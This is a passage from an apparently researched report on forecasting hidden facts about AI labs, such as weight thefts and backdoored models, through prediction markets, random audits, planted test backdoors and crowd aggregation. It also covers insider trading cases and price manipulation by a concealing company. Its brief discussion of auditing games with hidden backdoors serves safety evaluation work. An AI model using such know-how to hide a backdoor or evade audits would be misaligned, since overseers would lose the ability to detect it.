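The formula uses the market's final forecast in place of the unknown answer, so it rewards traders for moving the market towards that forecast. A trader who moves the market from 20% to 40% receives 0.30 if the final forecast is 60%, and loses 0.19 if it is 10%.

The argument for honesty starts from the fact that traders maximise their expected payment by reporting what they expect the final forecast to be on average. If a trader reports honestly and later traders believe them, this average is the trader's own probability, since anyone who expected further evidence to raise their probability on balance should have raised it already. A lie could pull the final forecast towards itself, but this effect weakens as later traders bring more independent evidence. The number of different pieces of evidence that a trader could credibly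 claim to have is also limited. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, with enough later traders, every possible lie lowers a trader's expected payment when everyone else is honest, so honest reporting is an equilibrium.

The proof assumes that traders are rational, care only about their expected payment and share a prior, and that they all know this about one another. Different pieces of evidence must lead to different probabilities, so that later traders can work out what each person saw. The traders' evidence must be independent given the truth. Every trader must know something useful, but nobody can have conclusive evidence, which rules out an insider who knows the answer for certain.

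If every trader's evidence is right 70% of the time, the condition in the paper guarantees honesty from anyone with at least six traders after them. But if one trader's evidence is right 99% of the time and everyone else's is right 55% of the time, the condition requires about 1,760 later traders. This is roughly the situation when one well-placed employee trades among a crowd of outsiders. Fewer traders might be enough, because the condition is cautious.

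An example from Srinivasan and colleagues shows why a trader might misreport. The market is at 50%, and a trader has evidence that will justify either 49% or 99%. The last trader comes next and knows almost nothing. If the evidence justifies 49%, reporting 49% earns a payment close to zero, but reporting 99% earns 0.64, because the last trader believes the report and ends the market near 99%.

Some traders may also care more about the price than about the payment. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* (2024), Peter McCluskey objects that when a market pays out on its own price, a manipulator can push the price and nobody has a reliable reward for pushing it back. He accepts that closing the market at random reduces the problem. If four of 40 traders are manipulators, there is a 10% chance that one of them makes the final forecast. In markets settled by the truth, manipulators may even help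 because, as Robin Hanson argues in *Rah Price Manipulators*, their bad bets attract informed traders who profit by correcting them.

As well as random closing, the designers suggest averaging several final forecasts or having trusted people forecast last. Averaging makes the benchmark less variable, but if a tenth of traders are manipulators, they will still supply, on average, a tenth of the forecasts being averaged. Trusted people would help more, but organisers would have to find people everyone trusts, and the market would depend on their judgement. Srinivasan and colleagues also show that if everyone repeats the same forecast, nobody after the first trader earns anything from the formula, which makes this less attractive than honesty. None of this would deter someone hiding a theft who is willing to lose money to keep it looking unlikely.

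The design also fails when all the traders have read the same news. Suppose their only evidence is one article, and such articles appear in 70% of cases with a theft and 30% of cases without one. With a 20% prior, the probability should be 37%, however many traders have read the article. If three traders in turn update on it, each treating the earlier forecasts as independent evidence, the market reaches 76%. No later outcome exposes the mistake, and the market pays traders who share it.

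An insider who knows that the article is wrong may be worse off. If the insider moves the market from 37% to 1%, and later traders ignore the move and return it to 37%, the insider loses 1.05. McCluskey thinks it is safer to assume that traders are honest if there is some chance that the truth will settle the market.

### Auditing a few cases at random

An organiser can create that chance by paying for audits. Suppose forecasters give the probability of a backdoor in each of 200 models, and each audit costs $100,000. Auditing every model would cost $20 million, so the organiser instead picks ten at random after forecasting closes and audits only those. The audits settle those ten questions. The organiser voids the other 190 questions, so traders get their money back and forecasters get no score on them.

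This preserves honesty because the lottery affects every possible answer equally. An audit probability of *a* multiplies the expected Brier penalty given earlier, (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), by *a*, so an honest report still has the lowest expected penalty as long as *a* is above zero. Similarly, with a perfect audit, the expected profit from buying a contract that pays $1 is *a* times the difference between the buyer's belief and the price. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* gives the example of forecasts about ten scientific studies. If researchers will repeat even one study, chosen at random, forecasters have a reason to be honest about all ten.

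The drawback, as Manifold notes, is that forecasters have less to gain from doing the work. If the chance of an audit is one in twenty, the organiser can restore the average reward by multiplying payments by 20, but the uncertainty may still put off people who dislike risk.

If organisers audit only suspicious cases, the fair price can change. Suppose a forecaster thinks a backdoor is 10% likely, and the organiser has private information that leads to audits of 60% of backdoored models and 10% of clean ones. With perfect audits, the fair price is then the chance of a backdoor among audited models:

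(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 40%

A trader who thinks a backdoor is 10% likely should therefore buy at 30%. The problem disappears if the organiser sets each model's chance of an audit in advance, publishes it and then draws lots to decide which models to audit. Suspicious models can have a higher chance of being audited, because forecasters can take the published figure into account before they answer.

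Letting the market price decide what to audit is more dangerous. If the organiser audits only models with a closing price above 30%, a concealer can bet against the claim until the price falls below that level. The organiser then voids the question and returns the concealer's money, so the manipulation costs nothing. Letting companies refuse an audit after the draw causes a similar problem, because those with something to hide are more likely to refuse.

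Voiding a disclosure question whenever nothing comes out also selects cases by their answer. A theft may come to light, but it is rare for anyone to prove that no theft took place. Nearly all the questions that settle will settle as "yes", so the fair price will be close to 100% even when a theft is very unlikely.

Audits themselves make mistakes, and traders should allow for them. If an audit with sensitivity *s* and false-positive rate *f* settles the question:

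price = P(true) × *s* + P(false) × *f*

If an audit has a sensitivity (*s*) of 80% and a false-positive rate (*f*) of 5%, a contract that pays $1 if the audit reports a flaw should trade at 12.5% when traders put the chance of a flaw at 10%, because 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.125. Even a trader certain that there is no flaw should pay up to 5 cents for the contract, and one certain that there is a flaw should pay at most 80 cents. A reader can recover the traders' belief by subtracting *f* from the price and dividing by *s* − *f*, but only with the right sensitivity. If traders know that the audit catches only 40% of well-hidden flaws, a price of 12.5% reflects a belief of about 21%, and a reader who assumes 80% will wrongly infer 10%.

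### Planting the answer

Organisers can avoid audit errors by creating the hidden fact themselves. For example, they could train 50 models, put backdoors in ten of them, and ask forecasters how likely each model is to have one. Because the organisers know the answers, they can score the forecasts immediately, including those for the 40 models with no backdoor. This isn't possible with questions that depend on disclosure, because if nothing is disclosed, the hidden fact could be either true or false. Auditing games also use planted facts, with one team hiding a property in a model and another team looking for it without knowing what it is.

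Thefts and unreported failures are harder to plant, but it can be done. A company could have a trusted team copy a decoy file from its servers, then ask its security staff a month later how likely it is that somebody took the file. It could also stage a failure in a test and see whether outside reviewers suspect one after reading the published summary. In both cases the organisers have to keep the answer secret, because a forecaster who learns it from them will seem more skilled than they are.

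Planted test models can also encourage honest forecasts about real ones. Forecasters who can't tell the two apart have to treat every model as one that might count towards their score. But the organisers need to watch the base rate of backdoors among the test models. Suppose half of the test models have backdoors, compared with 2% of real models, and a forecaster finds evidence that is four times as likely with a backdoor as without one. The right answer is 80% for a test model but only about 8% for a real one. If only the test models count, forecasters who can't tell them apart do best by answering 80% for both.

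The organisers can correct for this by using the strength of the evidence instead of the raw forecast. If a forecaster starts from even odds and answers 80%, the evidence has multiplied the odds by four, and the organisers can apply the same multiplier to the 2% prior. They can't correct as easily for the difference between their own backdoors and a real attacker's. A forecaster may score well by recognising the habits of the team that planted the test backdoors, and the multiplier would then be too large for a backdoor that somebody else had hidden.

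## How well do crowds do when none of their members knows the answer?

A crowd's average can beat most of its members because errors in opposite directions cancel and because the average combines clues that different people hold. But if nobody has any evidence about a particular model, a thousand sensible estimates of the probability that it has a backdoor will average out to the base rate, just as estimates of the probability that a coin under a cup shows heads will average out to 50%.

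### What averaging can and cannot do

Suppose outsiders estimate what share of an AI company's staff can copy its weights, and a typical estimate is wrong by 20 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the average of five estimates is typically wrong by about 9 points, and the average of 100 by 2. The improvement is smaller if people make some of the same mistakes. For *n* estimates with a typical error of *σ* and a correlation of *ρ* between their errors:

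typical error of the average = *σ* √[*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*]

With a correlation of 0.5, five people reduce the error only to about 15 points, and no crowd of any size can get it below 14.

An average of probabilities may be wrong even when every forecaster has reasoned perfectly. Suppose five forecasters all start with a 20% prior that somebody has stolen a lab's weights. Each then finds one clue that is twice as likely if there was a theft as if there wasn't. The clue doubles each forecaster's odds from 1:4 to 1:2, so all five forecast 33%, and their average is also 33%.

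If each of the five forecasters found a different clue, and the clues are independent given the truth, the odds should double five times, from 1:4 to 8:1. That is a probability of 89%, so the average forecast of 33% is much too low. If all five read the same news story, there is only one clue and 33% is right. The forecasts are identical in the two cases, so no formula that uses only the forecasts can be right in both.

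Experts' evidence can also partly overlap when each has seen something different. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), two experts forecast the next toss of a coin with an unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely. Each has privately seen a different earlier toss come up heads, so each gives a 2/3 chance of heads. Someone who knew about both tosses would say 3/4. Each toss alone doubles the even starting odds, but doubling them twice would give 4/5, which is slightly too high because both tosses are evidence about the same bias.

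### Pushing the average outward

Forecasters often average log-odds instead of probabilities. The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. To correct for scattered clues, an organiser can multiply the average by a factor *a*:

ln[*P*/(1 − *P*)] = *a* × average of ln[*pᵢ*/(1 − *pᵢ*)]

If *a* is 1, the result is the plain average. If *a* is greater than 1, the result is further from 50% than the average, which forecasters call extremizing. With *a* = 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%.

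How far to extremize an average forecast (move it away from the middle) depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. According to *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015), the average of a team that works closely together needs little extremizing, while the average of forecasts from very different sources needs a lot. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows that, in its model, an average is more likely than not to need extremizing if some forecasters know more than others, but that extremizing does not always improve it. Sometimes the average should instead move towards the middle, and *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) finds that this becomes more common as forecasters share more of their information.

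For rare facts, the usual formula can push the wrong way. In the theft example, *a* = 2 turns the average of 33% into 20%, as if nobody had found a clue at all. The formula measures each forecast from 50%, but the forecasters started at 20% and their clues moved them up. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* therefore recommends including the prior. One way to do so is to extremize only the movement away from the prior, *p*₀:

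ln[*P*/(1 − *P*)] = ln[*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)] + *a* × average of {ln[*pᵢ*/(1 − *pᵢ*)] − ln[*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)]}

Now *a* = 5 gives 89%, which is the right answer for five separate clues. For one shared story, the right answer is 33%, which *a* = 1 gives, and using *a* = 5 would wrongly raise it to 89%.

Organisers usually choose *a* by checking which value would have worked best on past questions. Few questions about hidden facts about AI companies have been settled, so it makes more sense to ask forecasters what evidence they used. If most of them cite the same two articles, *a* should be close to 1.

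### Markets on published findings

The best evidence on crowds and hidden facts comes from prediction markets on whether scientific findings will replicate, meaning that a new experiment with the same method will find the same effect. The effect already either exists or doesn't, and usually nobody is hiding the answer. The result of the new experiment also depends partly on chance, since it can miss a real effect.

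Dreber and colleagues (2015) ran prediction markets in 2012 and 2014 on whether psychology findings would replicate. The traders, mostly academics, could read the original papers and the plans for the new experiments. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) gives the results for 40 findings, of which 15 replicated. The final market price was on the right side of 50% for 28 of the 40, or 70%. A survey of the same traders before the market opened was right for only 23, or 58%. Predicting failure every time would have been right for 25.

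Gordon and colleagues then pooled these markets with three later sets, for a total of 103 findings in psychology, economics and other social sciences. The markets were right 73% of the time and the surveys 66%, a difference that could easily be chance. The markets' forecasts were closer to the outcomes on average, missing by 0.38 against 0.42 for the surveys. The traders were too optimistic, with an average price of 63% when only 49% of the findings replicated. They were more reliable when they doubted a finding, as 28 of the 31 findings priced below 50% failed to replicate, but so did 25 of the other 72. Gordon and colleagues suggest that some of those failures may have been real effects that a small experiment missed.

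The traders seem to have run out of new information to trade on quickly. The markets ran for up to two weeks, but about 65% of the improvement in accuracy came in the first hour, and trades near the end were mostly noise.

Much of what the traders knew may have come from the studies' p-values. A p-value measures how surprising a study's data would be if there were no effect, and smaller values mean stronger evidence. Findings with an original p-value of 0.005 or less replicated 74% of the time, and the rest 28% of the time. Those rates imply that predicting replication for the first group and failure for the second would have been right for about 73% of findings, the same as the markets. The market prices still tracked the outcomes more closely, with a correlation of 0.58 against 0.46. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, a market's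 starting prices were based on p-values and were right 76% of the time, while the final prices after trading were right 69% of the time. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but trading showed no clear benefit.

Newer results are similar or slightly worse. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody et al., 2026) collected forecasts on 3,000 papers and checked them against 37 new experiments. Markets were right 73% of the time and structured discussion groups 68%. Both had an AUC of 0.76, meaning a finding that replicated had a 76% chance of getting a higher forecast than one that didn't, compared with 50% for guessing.

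In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) screened for insiders by asking people who signed up whether they had inside information, and they excluded one member of the replication team. The market and the survey each predicted 18 of 28 findings correctly (64%), while predicting success every time would have been right for 16. The market's Brier score was 0.22, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% to everything. The researchers conclude that running a replication is much more informative than predicting one.

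A crowd of specialists who can read the full paper can discriminate moderately well, but is too trusting on average. Outsiders judging whether a lab has had a theft or a failure have nothing comparable to read, so there is no reason to expect them to do better.

### The LK-99 markets

In July 2023 a team in South Korea announced that a material called LK-99 conducted electricity without resistance at room temperature and normal pressure. Laboratories around the world tried to make it, and people bet on whether they would succeed. By 29 August, the main market on Manifold had more than 5,000 traders and 40,000 trades (Manifold, *Will there be a popular market on a new claimed superconductor*, 2023).

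The price peaked in the 40s on Manifold and reached the 40s to 50s on Polymarket and Kalshi, where people bet real money. By late August, after evidence against the claim emerged, the Manifold price had fallen to between 5% and 10%. These figures come from Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (2023), in which Alexander argues that the markets were "dumb" and had followed media excitement instead of expert opinion. A longer-running Metaculus question, *Will any peer-reviewed replication attempt before 2025 confirm the discovery* (2023), ended at 0.1% and settled as "no".

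One false claim can't show that a price of 45% was unreasonable, because claims at that price should turn out false more often than not. Alexander's better evidence is that the largest bets against LK-99 on Manifold came from superforecasters and traders with strong records, while the largest bets in favour came from people with neither credential. He bet against it himself at the time, though he made only about $30 in real money. He thinks skilled traders bet too little to outweigh everyone who wanted the exciting answer. The excitement had also brought newcomers to Manifold, and Astral Codex Ten's *Surely Nobody’s Going To Rig A US Election To Make A Buck* puts the increase in active users at around 500.

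The price of a bet on replication, like that of a disclosure question, may understate how much traders believed the claim itself. The Polymarket contract paid out only if independent researchers replicated the result at least twice by the end of 2023. Metaculus' *Will the first independent replication attempt confirm the discovery* (2023) had stricter rules, and its 417 forecasters put the chance lower, at 10%. Alexander thinks the wording explains the difference.

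Like the five forecasters who had read one story, traders in the three markets were following the same posts and videos, so their similar prices were not three independent opinions. Laboratories corrected the price by making the material and measuring it. Nobody outside a company can run such a test for a suspected theft, so a price that excitement had raised to 45% might stay there.

### Guesses about undisclosed models

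There seems to be no systematic record of scored crowd guesses about facts that AI companies haven't disclosed, such as who made an anonymous model or how large a model is. One reason is that many of these questions never get an answer. For example, Polymarket had a market on how many parameters (weights) OpenAI's GPT-4 would have. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023) noted that the model came out about a month after the market opened, but OpenAI didn't give the number. Such forecasts still can't be scored.

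In one case the truth did come out within days. In spring 2024 a model called gpt2-chatbot appeared on the LMSYS arena, a website where people compare AI models' answers, and nobody said who had made it. Users suspected OpenAI. Willison (2024) reported on 8 May, in *gpt2-chatbot confirmed as OpenAI*, that they were right, after an error message exposed details of OpenAI's systems.

This is weak evidence of skill. A general suspicion isn't a probability that anyone can score, the chatbot's name hinted at OpenAI because an earlier OpenAI model was called GPT-2, and people tend to remember the guesses that turned out well. A Manifold market, *What is true about gpt2-chatbot?*, did price separate claims about the model. The claim that its knowledge stopped in or before January 2024 settled as "yes". Users can investigate a model's knowledge cutoff by asking it about recent events, but they can't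 measure its size that way. The claim that the model had fewer than 10 billion parameters was still unsettled, with a price of 10%.

A proper record would include every anonymous model whose maker later came forward, with a forecast saved before the announcement, whether the crowd was right or wrong. This record would be fairly easy to collect, but it would cover secrets that companies meant to reveal soon anyway, and crowds may do worse on ones that companies want to keep.

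### AI forecasters and leaked answers

AI systems now forecast and trade alongside people. De Neufville (2026), who works with one of the companies that build these systems, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that in August 2026 they held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament open to both people and AI. They can read far more public material than a person, which should help when the clues to a hidden fact are scattered across filings, job adverts and posts.

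It is hard to measure how well AI models forecast answers they don't know. The quick way to test a forecaster is a backtest, in which the forecaster answers an already settled question as if it didn't know the outcome. But an AI model may have read the answer during training. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that telling a model to ignore anything after a certain date doesn't work, because models can't reliably judge which of their knowledge is too recent.

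Search tools can leak answers too. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020. The results still favoured American politics, although the date had no special political meaning until the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Even a low rate of leakage matters, because a single leaked page may contain the whole answer. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes one system that appeared to match superforecasters in a backtest, but 1.65% of its search results contained leaks. *AI forecasting in 2026* also argues that no claim of matching superforecasters had yet properly ruled out leakage or luck.

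The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. If a forecast on whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100 is graded in 2025, the answer must be "no", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one set, and at least 10% in another, were easy for this kind of reason.

These problems are particularly bad for hidden facts. The only thefts and failures with known answers are those that became public, so news about them is probably in the training data. Nearly all the answers will also be "yes", as with disclosure questions that are voided when nothing comes out, so a model that always answers "yes" will seem accurate.

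Organisers can get around this by planting facts whose answers have never been online, or by saving forecasts now and scoring them if the truth emerges. They can also ask a model with no search tool only about secrets revealed after its release. Paleka and colleagues recommend using the release date rather than the official training cutoff, because a model sometimes has information about events after that cutoff.

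### How AI forecasters compare with people

Most recent comparisons use future events, whose answers can't leak because they don't exist yet. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from 2024, so the AI systems weren't being compared with current human forecasters. Good Judgment has a stake in the result because it sells human forecasts, but the Forecasting Research Institute had listed the same weakness and planned a new round of human forecasts for the autumn.

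A more serious problem is that half of ForecastBench's questions come with a market price that forecasters can copy, whereas most hidden facts about AI companies have no busy market. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested 527 entries against the market. After allowing for the number of tests, 442 did significantly worse than the price and none did significantly better, although one AI system and the superforecasters came close. The benchmark's own baseline models, which lack the leading systems' tools, scored 68.1 when they saw the price, less than the 70.9 they would have got by copying it. Without the price they scored 51.5, barely above the 50 for always answering 50%.

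Metaculus' own tournaments reduce the copying problem by hiding the professional forecasters' answers from the bots. A team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in the spring 2026 tournament. Wilson (2026) reported on 1 December, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, that the latest gap was 0.26 points, which is far too small to distinguish from a tie. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

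Small teams of bots did better than large ones. The median forecast of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points per question. In the spring, the best bot lost by 4.5 points and teams of two to ten lost by about 2, so a few bots were enough to get the benefit of averaging. Metaculus attributes the decline in larger teams to the weaker bots in them. Many bots also use the same few models and news services, which would limit the gain from averaging even if all the bots were equally good.

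On questions about settled facts, the results for AI are less impressive. *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* describes a Center for Open Science competition for programs that predict whether published findings replicate. None of the ten teams beat the baseline Brier score of 0.25 in the first round, all 15 did in the second, and only eight of 15 did in the third, which covered health research. The third-round programs could still discriminate between claims, since 61% of those they rated highest replicated, against 29% of those they rated lowest. Their calibration was worse, perhaps because they had learned from earlier rounds in which more than half of the claims replicated, while only 46% did in the third.

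*Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI systems in an earlier research programme could not tell findings that replicate from findings that don't. Adding human traders may help. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, 2026) found that markets with both human and AI traders did at least as well as AI-only markets, with a few exceptions.

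## What happens when someone in the crowd does know?

One insider can correct a price that thousands of outsiders have got wrong, as long as betting on the truth is profitable. It usually is for a launch date, but often isn't for a theft or failure that a company means to hide. In those cases, an insider may even profit by betting against what they know to be true.

### How an insider moves a price

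Suppose a prediction market lets people bet on whether a lab will announce by the end of the year that somebody has stolen its weights. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) describes a pricing rule that Manifold uses. A program holds a stock of "yes" and "no" contracts and trades with anyone. The price of "yes" is the share of "no" contracts in the stock, and each trade must leave the number of "yes" contracts multiplied by the number of "no" contracts unchanged.

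With 900 "yes" and 100 "no" contracts in stock, the price is 10%. An employee who has seen a draft of the announcement spends $200 on "yes". The program uses the $200 to add 200 contracts of each kind, since a matching pair always pays out exactly $1, and then gives the employee 800 "yes" contracts. That leaves 300 of each kind, which keeps the product at 90,000 and raises the price to 50%. The employee has paid an average of 25 cents for contracts that will pay $1, for a profit of $600.

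Other traders see only the bet, and they can treat it like a positive test result. If such a bet turns up in 30% of cases where an announcement is coming and 3% of cases where none is, it multiplies the odds of an announcement by ten. A 10% prior becomes 53%, so other traders have little reason to push the price back. If excitable gamblers make such bets in 15% of the cases with no announcement, the probability rises only to 18%, and others should sell. The absence of such a bet is weak evidence against an announcement, since with the first pair of figures it lowers the 10% only to about 7%.

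### Why outsiders may leave

Anyone who offers to trade with all comers loses money to those who know the answer. Suppose a claim is 10% likely, a fifth of traders know whether it is true, and the rest bet on "yes" or "no" at random. The next trader's bet raises the probability to 14% if it is on "yes" and lowers it to 7% if it is on "no". To break even, a dealer has to sell a $1 "yes" contract at 14 cents and buy it at 7. If half the traders know the answer, those prices become 25 cents and about 4. Traders who don't know the answer pay for that gap, so some of them stop trading. Informed traders then make up more of the market, and the gap widens again.

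Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, looked for this effect in 41.6 million trades on Kalshi. Informed trading moved prices more in "single-name" markets, which ask whether a particular person or company will do something, than in broader ones. But the gap between buying and selling prices was only modestly wider, and dealers earned twice as much per contract, because outsiders bet too eagerly on "yes" and their losses make up for what dealers lose to insiders. In single-name markets, about 61% of outsiders' bets are on "yes", but that side wins only about 32% of the time (Edelstein 2026, *Study's Finding*).

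Insiders therefore don't necessarily drive other traders out of a market that attracts many hopeful outsiders. A question about a lab's access logs would probably attract fewer outsiders than one about its next product.

### Bets on AI announcements

In May 2023 a Manifold user who knew a public statement on AI was coming opened three markets on whether one would appear by the end of May, June or July. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, was collecting signatures for a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Traders without inside knowledge pushed the May market from 50% down to 10%. Then people who had seen or heard about the text began to buy. The center asked the user to delete the market, but Manifold had no policy of deleting markets to protect secrets and left it up.

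Some insiders disguised what they were doing. They filled the comments with jokes, and a few agreed not to buy above 55% so that they could keep buying at a low price. One of the site's best forecasters was 95% sure somebody had inside information, but thought the release date was uncertain and lost play money by betting against May. Less than half an hour before the center announced the statement on Twitter, the price was still 59%, although several traders had known the date for about a week. The market did tip off some outsiders, but its price stayed well below the probability that the insiders' information justified.

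In February 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an unnamed employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* summarises Wired's story, including an analysis by the financial data platform Unusual Whales. Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 wallets (traders' accounts), on subjects such as the release dates of GPT-5 and the video model Sora. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, the owners of 13 of these wallets opened them and bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date. VCPost's *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) adds that the owner of a new wallet won more than $16,000 by betting that Sam Altman would return as chief executive after his removal in November 2023, and then stopped using it.

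These are counts of suspicious patterns, and they don't establish how many OpenAI employees were trading. One person can open 13 wallets, and a lucky outsider can look like an insider once the result is known. The allegations against a Google software engineer are more specific. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* alleges that the engineer used an internal data tool marked confidential, risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket in late 2025 and made about $1.2 million. One bet was on who would top Google's list of the year's most-searched people, according to Axios' *Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case* (2026). The defence has told the judge that it may contest the charges in several ways, according to Law360's *Defense Gears Up To Fight Polymarket Insider Trading Case*.

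### What platforms and governments have done

Kalshi bans insider trading. In February 2026 it announced that it had suspended a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast for two years and fined him $20,000, after he traded about $4,000 with near-perfect success on markets about the videos. His employer then fired him (Associated Press, 2026). In late March, Kalshi said it would block politicians and athletes from certain markets, and Polymarket banned trading on stolen confidential information or illegal tips, and trading by anyone able to influence the outcome. *Prediction markets have sparked a golden age of insider trading* (Roberts, 2026) describes both sets of rules. These measures have not ended the problem. *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump’s next press secretary* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that in October Kalshi was examining small bets that had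 correctly named the next White House press secretary.

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) issued an advisory in February after Kalshi's cases, and its enforcement director said in March that insider trading law applies to prediction markets. In November the CFTC completed a rule that will make exchanges collect data on traders' identities, and the new reporting system starts on 29 January 2027 (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). That should make it harder to hide behind a new account on a US exchange, though not on an offshore one.

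Congress has focused on betting by its own members. In June a House committee voted 5–4 for a bill that would stop them from betting on policy and elections, according to Ripon Advance's *Steil, Hinson pass their Stop Lawmakers from Predicting Act through committee* (2026). The bill would not affect employees of AI companies.

### Why launches and not failures?

All the known AI cases concern things that a company was about to make public. This is partly because people find insider trading by looking back from an announcement for bets that were too well timed. If a failure never comes out, there is no date to look back from, so the lack of known cases involving hidden failures is only weak evidence that nobody has bet on them.

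But there are good reasons to expect few of them. Engineers, marketing staff and business partners may all know a launch date, so it is hard to tell which of them placed a bet. But only a handful of security staff, managers and lawyers may know about a theft, and the company could question them all. The sums are also small. The earlier Manifold market on stolen weights uses play money, and even the invented trade above made only $600. If that trade carried a 1% chance of losing a job worth $200,000, the expected cost would be $2,000. An engineer who wants the failure known could report it instead, and the law may protect staff who do.

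The bigger obstacle is that the contract settles on what becomes public by the deadline. Suppose an engineer is certain that somebody stole the weights, but also knows that the company plans to keep quiet and that the secret has only a 5% chance of coming out in time. If the market price is 10%, a "no" contract costs 90 cents and is worth 95, so the engineer profits by betting "no". That bet pushes the price down towards 5%, and outsiders who take the fall as good news about the lab's security are mistaken.

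The engineer could instead buy "yes" and leak the secret. That would move the price in the right direction, but Polymarket's rules forbid it, and the timing would give investigators an obvious lead.

Some of these markets may also be hard to list in the United States. CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 the CFTC approved a rule on how it will judge contracts tied to war, terrorism or unlawful acts. Stealing weights is a crime, so a contract on a theft could be judged under that rule.

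### A concealer who trades

In the example, the employee raised the price from 10% to 50% by spending $200. A company that wanted the theft to look unlikely could push the price back to 10% by buying 800 "no" contracts for $600. It would lose the $600 if the theft came out, but that is tiny compared with the damage from the theft. If the theft stayed secret until the deadline, the contracts would pay $800, and the company would make $200 by hiding it.

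Hanson's argument that informed traders will correct a manipulator doesn't apply to a disclosure question. A concealer who is confident of keeping the secret is making a good bet by betting against disclosure, and a trader who knows about the theft has no reason to bet the other way.

Traders are slow to correct a price that somebody has pushed, even when no secret is involved. In an experiment on 817 Manifold markets, Rasooly and Rozzi chose at random whether to push each price up by 5 percentage points, push it down by 5, or leave it alone. The average gap between the markets pushed up and those pushed down started at 10 points. It was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days, so traders had undone only 44% of the effect in two months (41% in markets that hadn't yet settled). A follow-up on markets with a currency that users could exchange for dollars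 gave broadly similar results.

Markets with more traders, more activity or a matching question on Metaculus were harder to move. Markets on AI thefts have few of these defences. The experiment excluded markets with fewer than ten traders, so it would have left out the three-trader market on a Russian theft described earlier. It also placed only one bet in each market, while a concealer can keep betting. But Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that their pushes lasted partly because they were small enough to look plausible, and a sudden fall from 50% to 10% might not look plausible.

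*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) also found in a simulation that very wealthy traders can distort prices for a time, and it mainly suggests limiting the size of orders. A limit would help against one big account, but a company could spread its bets over many people. An artificially low price could do harm if a customer or regulator relied on it. In 2003, when the US government was planning a market on political events in the Middle East, the economist Joseph Stiglitz warned that manipulation of a market with few participants could create "a false sense of security".

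### Should insiders be allowed to trade?

Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, told Axios that the site "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market", according to Gizmodo. This is the main argument for letting insiders trade. Excluding the people who know most is likely to make the price less accurate, especially in a market on a concealed fact, where traders may have little other information. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, argues for banning insider trading but thinks markets help to enforce bans, because transparent trading helps to expose insiders (Stephanie, 2026, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*).

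US prosecutors see insider trading as a breach of duty. They allege that the Google engineer took his employer's information and used it for profit. Leaks can also hurt people who have a legitimate reason to wait. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said that an early leak could have left the center without a press release ready. An organisation that fears such leaks will tell fewer of its own staff, which could make failures harder to notice. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) describes a more dangerous kind of leak.

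Auditors could also be tempted to bet on what they find. An employee of the accounting firm KPMG reportedly faces charges over bets on the firm's audit clients (Tupikova, 2026, *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients*). AI companies would have a good reason to refuse deep access to auditors who were free to place such bets. An engineer who discovered a flaw could earn more by spending a week buying contracts before telling anyone.

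The case for banning insider trading seems stronger for launches, since the public gains little from learning a release date two days early. Learning about a hidden failure would help the public much more, but disclosure questions give insiders little reason to reveal one, so allowing them to trade would not help much. Random audits would give them a reason, because an engineer who knew that a model had a backdoor could profit from buying "yes" even if the company never meant to admit it, as long as the audit was likely to find it.

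### The surprisingly popular method

Organisers can also look for an informed minority without running a market. Prelec and colleagues devised the surprisingly popular method, which collects the same answers and predictions as the Bayesian truth serum described earlier. It picks the answer that more people gave than the group predicted. If 40% say "yes" and the group predicted 25%, the method picks "yes", even though 60% said "no".

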